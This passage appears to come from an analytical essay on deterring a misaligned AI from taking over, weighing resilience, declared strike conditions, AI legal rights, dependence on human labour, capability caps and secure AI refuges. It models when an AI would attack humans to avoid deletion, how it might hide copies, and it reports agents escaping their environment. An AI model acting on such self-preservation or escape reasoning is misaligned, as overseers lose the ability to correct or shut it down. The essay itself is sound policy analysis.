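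In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare similarly for artificial general intelligence by making its AI industry more resilient and developing counters to its rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

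Both proposals concern competition between states, but resilience would also help against a misaligned AI. Water, food, electricity and telephone systems that work without AI would make a takeover slower and harder. This would raise *c* without changing *q*, because these systems threaten nobody.

It is less clear that protecting the AI industry would help, because backup power, stronger buildings and spare sites also protect whatever AI is running inside. In the earlier example of an AI that could keep running from any one of ten sites, humans had a 0.35 chance of destroying it if they could knock out each site with probability 0.9. If stronger buildings cut that probability to 0.8, the overall chance would fall to 0.11. Operators could reduce this harm by also installing manual cut-offs, so that a data centre could withstand a foreign attack but its own staff could still shut it down.

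Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs to make it harder for them to act together. If a takeover needed four separate systems, and each independently had a 50 per cent chance of joining, all four would join about 6 per cent of the time. Systems with different designs might still make less independent choices if they had learned from much the same human writing.

### A less alarming threat

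Governments could publish the conditions under which they would destroy an AI's hardware, and promise not to attack otherwise. If the AI believed the promise, *q* would fall. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a similar approach for states, with mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of preventive war.

Salib and Goldstein consider a law that gives AIs a right not to be switched off, deleted or reprogrammed, but lets companies keep directing their work. In their model, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI keeps the peace because fighting would bring it only 1,000. However, Salib and Goldstein doubt that an AI would believe a promise of these rights.

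This result depends heavily on the numbers. The AI must get more than 1,000, or it will fight. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AI alone, and the AI would then gain by attacking them. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to satisfy both conditions. Humans would also have to give up profitable uses of the AI for as long as they kept the promise. An AI that was growing stronger would have more reason to doubt the promise, since humans might prefer to break it while they still could.

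A promise not to attack first is easier to believe if it is hard to break. Suppose that destroying an AI's hardware required the agreement of at least three of five governments, each deciding independently. If each government had a 20 per cent chance of supporting an unprovoked attack, the chance that at least three would agree is only about 6 per cent. If each had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing after a real attack by the AI, the chance that at least three would agree is 99 per cent, or 73 per cent if the AI had already disabled two of them. The rule would therefore reduce *q* much more than *s*.

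In practice, the same false alarm might frighten all five governments, which would raise the chance of an unprovoked attack above 6 per cent. An AI that disabled three of them would also prevent any retaliation. Reaching agreement takes time, so the rule suits bombing and permanent deletion better than disconnecting a building, which local teams could still do on their own authority.

Humans could also reduce what the AI would lose in a mistaken shutdown. They could promise to store an intact copy of any AI they switched off without provocation, and to delete every copy of one that attacked. If a stored copy were worth 0.3 to each AI, the contented one would no longer attack a vulnerable human capacity, and the greedy one's threshold would fall from 0.47 to 0.40. This works only if the AI values a stored copy and doubts that it could hide others.

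A promise of safety also protects an AI that is secretly preparing to attack. Governments could make the promise conditional on inspections and treat hidden copies or falsified records as violations. But if the list of violations grew long or vague, an AI with innocent intentions could break a condition by accident, and the promise would no longer reassure it.

Declared conditions might also limit a war that had already begun. Goldstein borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 suggested publishing price lists for attacks. Humans could announce that if the AI destroyed a particular city, they would destroy a particular one of its computing clusters. This would work only if the AI valued the cluster enough and humans could reach it.

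### Keeping AI dependent on people

Data centres need electricity, repairs and new chips, all of which depend on human workers. An AI that wiped out those workers would eventually lose its hardware, even if no human survived to order retaliation. Dependence therefore weakens the incentive to attack first without requiring humans to preserve a retaliatory force, identify the attacker or order a response. In the threshold model, it raises *c*.

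Suppose data centres would run for three years without people. If the AI values each year of operation at 0.9 of the year before, those three years are worth 2.71 units, compared with 10 for running forever, so a takeover would be worth at most 0.27. Waiting is worth 0.48 to the greedy AI when *q* is 0.2, so it would not attack even if humans had no chance of retaliating. If the hardware lasted ten years, a takeover would be worth up to 0.65 and the AI might attack. Taking over and waiting are worth the same if the hardware lasts a little over six years.

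An AI could attack before it had a complete robot workforce, as long as it could build one before its hardware failed. Large stocks of spare parts would give it more time, so its dependence on human workers could stop deterring it well before robots could do every job.

An AI's dependence on human labor also protects people's lives better than their freedom. An AI that needed electricians could pay or threaten them, and its need for them would give it no reason to spare people whose work it did not need. But coerced workers might refuse to work or sabotage the equipment, and chip-making involves so many specialists in so many countries that an AI might struggle to control them all.

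Salib and Goldstein expect people to stay better than AI at some physical work for a while, but probably not for long. They argue that comparative advantage could keep human labour valuable even after that. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but hires an accountant for $300 because the half-hour is worth $500 to her. An AI that was short of computing power might likewise pay people to maintain its servers. If it were short of energy instead, people would compete with it for that energy, and it might prefer to do without them.

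An AI has much less reason to avoid attacking people if it only gains from trading with them through comparative advantage than if it needs them to survive. A lawyer who hires an accountant to do her tax return would lose $200 if the accountant disappeared, but she could still file it herself. Similarly, an AI that depends on people to keep it running would cease to exist without them, but as robots improve, it could reach the point where it would lose only some convenient trade.

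Companies have a commercial reason to automate repairs, so AI's dependence on people will probably not last unless governments protect it. Governments might only need to keep people essential to a few steps, such as making advanced chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes the company as calling full automation dangerous. But the long-term role OpenAI describes for people is deciding what is worth doing, and a hostile AI could do without their decisions more easily than without their repairs.

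Salib and Goldstein also suggest a dead-hand system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. They think it could hurt an AI badly while harming people only modestly, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware. The harm to people would grow as more services came to rely on AI chips. A false alarm could also set the system off, and its effect would be slow because the AI could keep using the chips it already had.

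### Rights and trade

Threats of punishment do little to deter an AI that already expects humans to delete it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving it something to lose by allowing AIs to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Such opportunities would raise *w*.

A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, and the benefits would add up. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 to the attacker. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more from trading than it would have from a successful attack.

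That calculation assumes that a distant trade is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein think discounting would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only if both sides are patient. If each trade is worth γ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only when γ is above 0.9994. At a thousand trades a year, the AI would have to value a trade a year from now at more than about 55 per cent of one today. An AI that expected humans to withdraw its rights within months would not meet that condition.

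Studies of human groups give some support to the idea that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. They also cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups could hope to manage permanently without the others' labour, whereas an AI might hope to manage without human labour.

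Even if the rights worked as intended, they would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side might still attack because it feared the other. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are too weak to threaten humans. Humans would then be giving up profits they could easily have kept, which would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

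The main danger is that an AI could gain power by spending its earnings on weapons, political influence, or research to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to very weak AIs, which would remain controllable, or to overwhelmingly strong ones, which would have no reason to trade. Their model predicts war with AIs in between if they have no rights, so at worst, granting rights would delay that war. They concede that the delay could be disastrous if it gave the AI time to become unbeatable.

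Their reply relies on war being almost certain without rights. That holds in the prisoner's dilemma they chose, but not for an AI that would have kept the peace anyway. Wealth could make such an AI dangerous if its goals or circumstances later changed. In the threshold model, a rise of 0.15 in *w* lowers the greedy AI's threshold by about 0.13. If the AI used its wealth to buy computers that humans could not find, and *s* fell by more than the threshold did, giving it rights would make deterrence harder.

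To keep AIs from becoming too powerful, Salib and Goldstein would give them duties along with rights. AIs would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and they might have to disclose how they used their computing power. Courts could punish violations with fines or a ban on certain transactions, and penalties would be larger the more power the AI stood to gain. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves freely, because many copies could coordinate an attack, or a general right to privacy, because AIs could use it to develop new abilities in secret. They take no firm position on political rights, but Goldstein separately suggests that letting AIs take part in democratic institutions could make war less likely.

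Withholding legal rights may not keep AIs poor. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has raised the possibility of "self-sovereign" agents, outside human control, that earn money and buy their own computing power. An AI that can already do this illegally gains less power from legal rights, but it also has less reason to accept the duties that come with them.

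### Slower or capped growth

Slowing AI progress would make sudden shifts in power less likely. In the earlier example of a preventive war, humans had reason to attack if the AI's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.2 to more than about 0.23, so a jump to 0.5 would lead to war. If the AI instead gained at most three percentage points per period and conceded enough to humans each time, humans would always do better to keep the peace. After ten three-point gains, though, the AI's chance of winning would still reach 0.5. Slower growth can therefore prevent a war, but stopping humans' decline would require a lasting cap on the AI's power.

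A cap could give an AI that wanted to take over more reason to attack first, because waiting would no longer improve its odds. A cap is therefore safest if humans introduce it while an attack would still be hopeless.

Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI capabilities and restricting AI systems' ability to improve other AI systems. He also recommends wargames and better tests of abilities that matter in war, so that humans and AIs are less likely to disagree about who would win.

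In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and that developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. If the limits held, they might keep AI in the middle range of power, where humans can still do it serious harm.

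It is unclear what measure the limits would be based on. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code, so a model could stay within the limit and still become much better at disabling human defences.

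Anthropic has meanwhile slowed down on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on its decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But governments would probably need much longer to protect their denial capacity.

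A developer or country that slows down its AI work may fall behind. OpenAI has proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to The Decoder. However, some contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AI.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that even a self-interested country should not race. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so each does better by racing, whatever the other does. They reply that racing increases the risk of catastrophes such as preventive war and AI takeover, and that the winner might not dominate the loser. If these risks and doubts reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, for example,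 each country would do better to hold back as long as the other did.

They accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and think each country's choice influences the other's. In 2025 they did not believe a race had begun. Amodei now says American companies are in one, although a government may find it easier to stop a race between companies than a race between countries.

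### A secure existence for the AI

Goldstein and Salib credit the threat of a second strike with keeping the nuclear superpowers from total war. Hardware that humans could not destroy would do for an AI what hidden submarines do for the superpowers. The AI's *q* would fall almost to zero, and an AI that would attack only out of fear would no longer have a reason to. Humans would also have less reason to attack preventively, because the attack would fail. This would answer Totschnig's worry that the search for control could itself cause a war. Salib and Goldstein hope that humans and AIs might eventually resemble two superpowers, each too strong for the other to consider fighting.

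The comparison with submarines is seriously flawed because submarines protect a country's weapons but leave its cities exposed, and deterrence depends on that exposure. An AI's data centres fill the role of both weapons and cities. If humans could not reach the data centres in peacetime, they could not reach them after an attack either, so *s* would fall along with *q*. With both at zero, the AI would be in the same position as one facing humans with no denial capacity, so the contented AI would keep the peace and the greedy one would attack.

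Humans would probably not know whether the AI they were protecting was contented. In the example, a human ability to retaliate that can survive a first strike deters the AI whether or not it is contented, and doesn't give it a refuge. Securing the AI's existence is better only if the human ability to retaliate cannot be made survivable and the AI is probably contented.

Partial security might reduce the danger. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides could recognise a border. Humans would also know where at least some of the AI's hardware was. The AI would then have something like a city, which humans would normally leave alone but could attack in a war.

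An AI in Antarctica would also depend on ships for chips and machinery, at least at first. Humans could punish it with an embargo, which would take months or years to do serious damage. An embargo could not disarm either side in a single blow, so neither would have to act quickly in a crisis. This arrangement would last only until the AI could make its own chips, and it would fail if the AI had hidden copies elsewhere.

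Others would rather prevent a misaligned AI from ever becoming a party to deterrence. People can still choose whether to build an AI powerful enough to need deterring, whereas the Soviet Union already existed when American strategists began to think about deterring it. Developers also correct their mistakes by shutting down and retraining AIs. They could not correct an AI that had the wrong goals and a secure refuge, and it could use the refuge to copy itself, improve its abilities and prepare an attack. Similarly, Faisal quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future.

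Supporters of AI rights also stop well short of giving an AI physical security. Salib and Goldstein want an off-switch that works at least some of the time, and expect people to override AI rights if an AI does something frightening enough. Under their proposal, an AI's legal protection would depend on its behaviour, which is closer to the declared conditions discussed above than to the physical protection a submarine gives nuclear missiles.

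The case against ever bargaining with a misaligned AI is strongest if developers can reliably avoid creating one. Salib and Goldstein think banning such systems might be wise but doubt that a ban is feasible. According to Axios, Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios also reports that OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a more capable AI escaped and spread, it might be fairly secure whether or not humans agreed to let it exist. If humans then refused to negotiate, it would have no safe way to stop fighting.

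But a willingness to negotiate can do harm. Developers might take less care if they expected a failure to be tolerable. AIs might also learn that escaping could win them concessions. Humans could reduce this incentive to escape by offering better terms to AIs that stayed under inspection than to any that had escaped, as long as they kept to this policy when an escaped AI threatened them.

The two camps disagree about what to offer an AI, but both need switches that still work after an attack. A government that refuses to bargain needs them to stop a misaligned AI, and one that is willing to bargain needs them so that the AI has something to lose.
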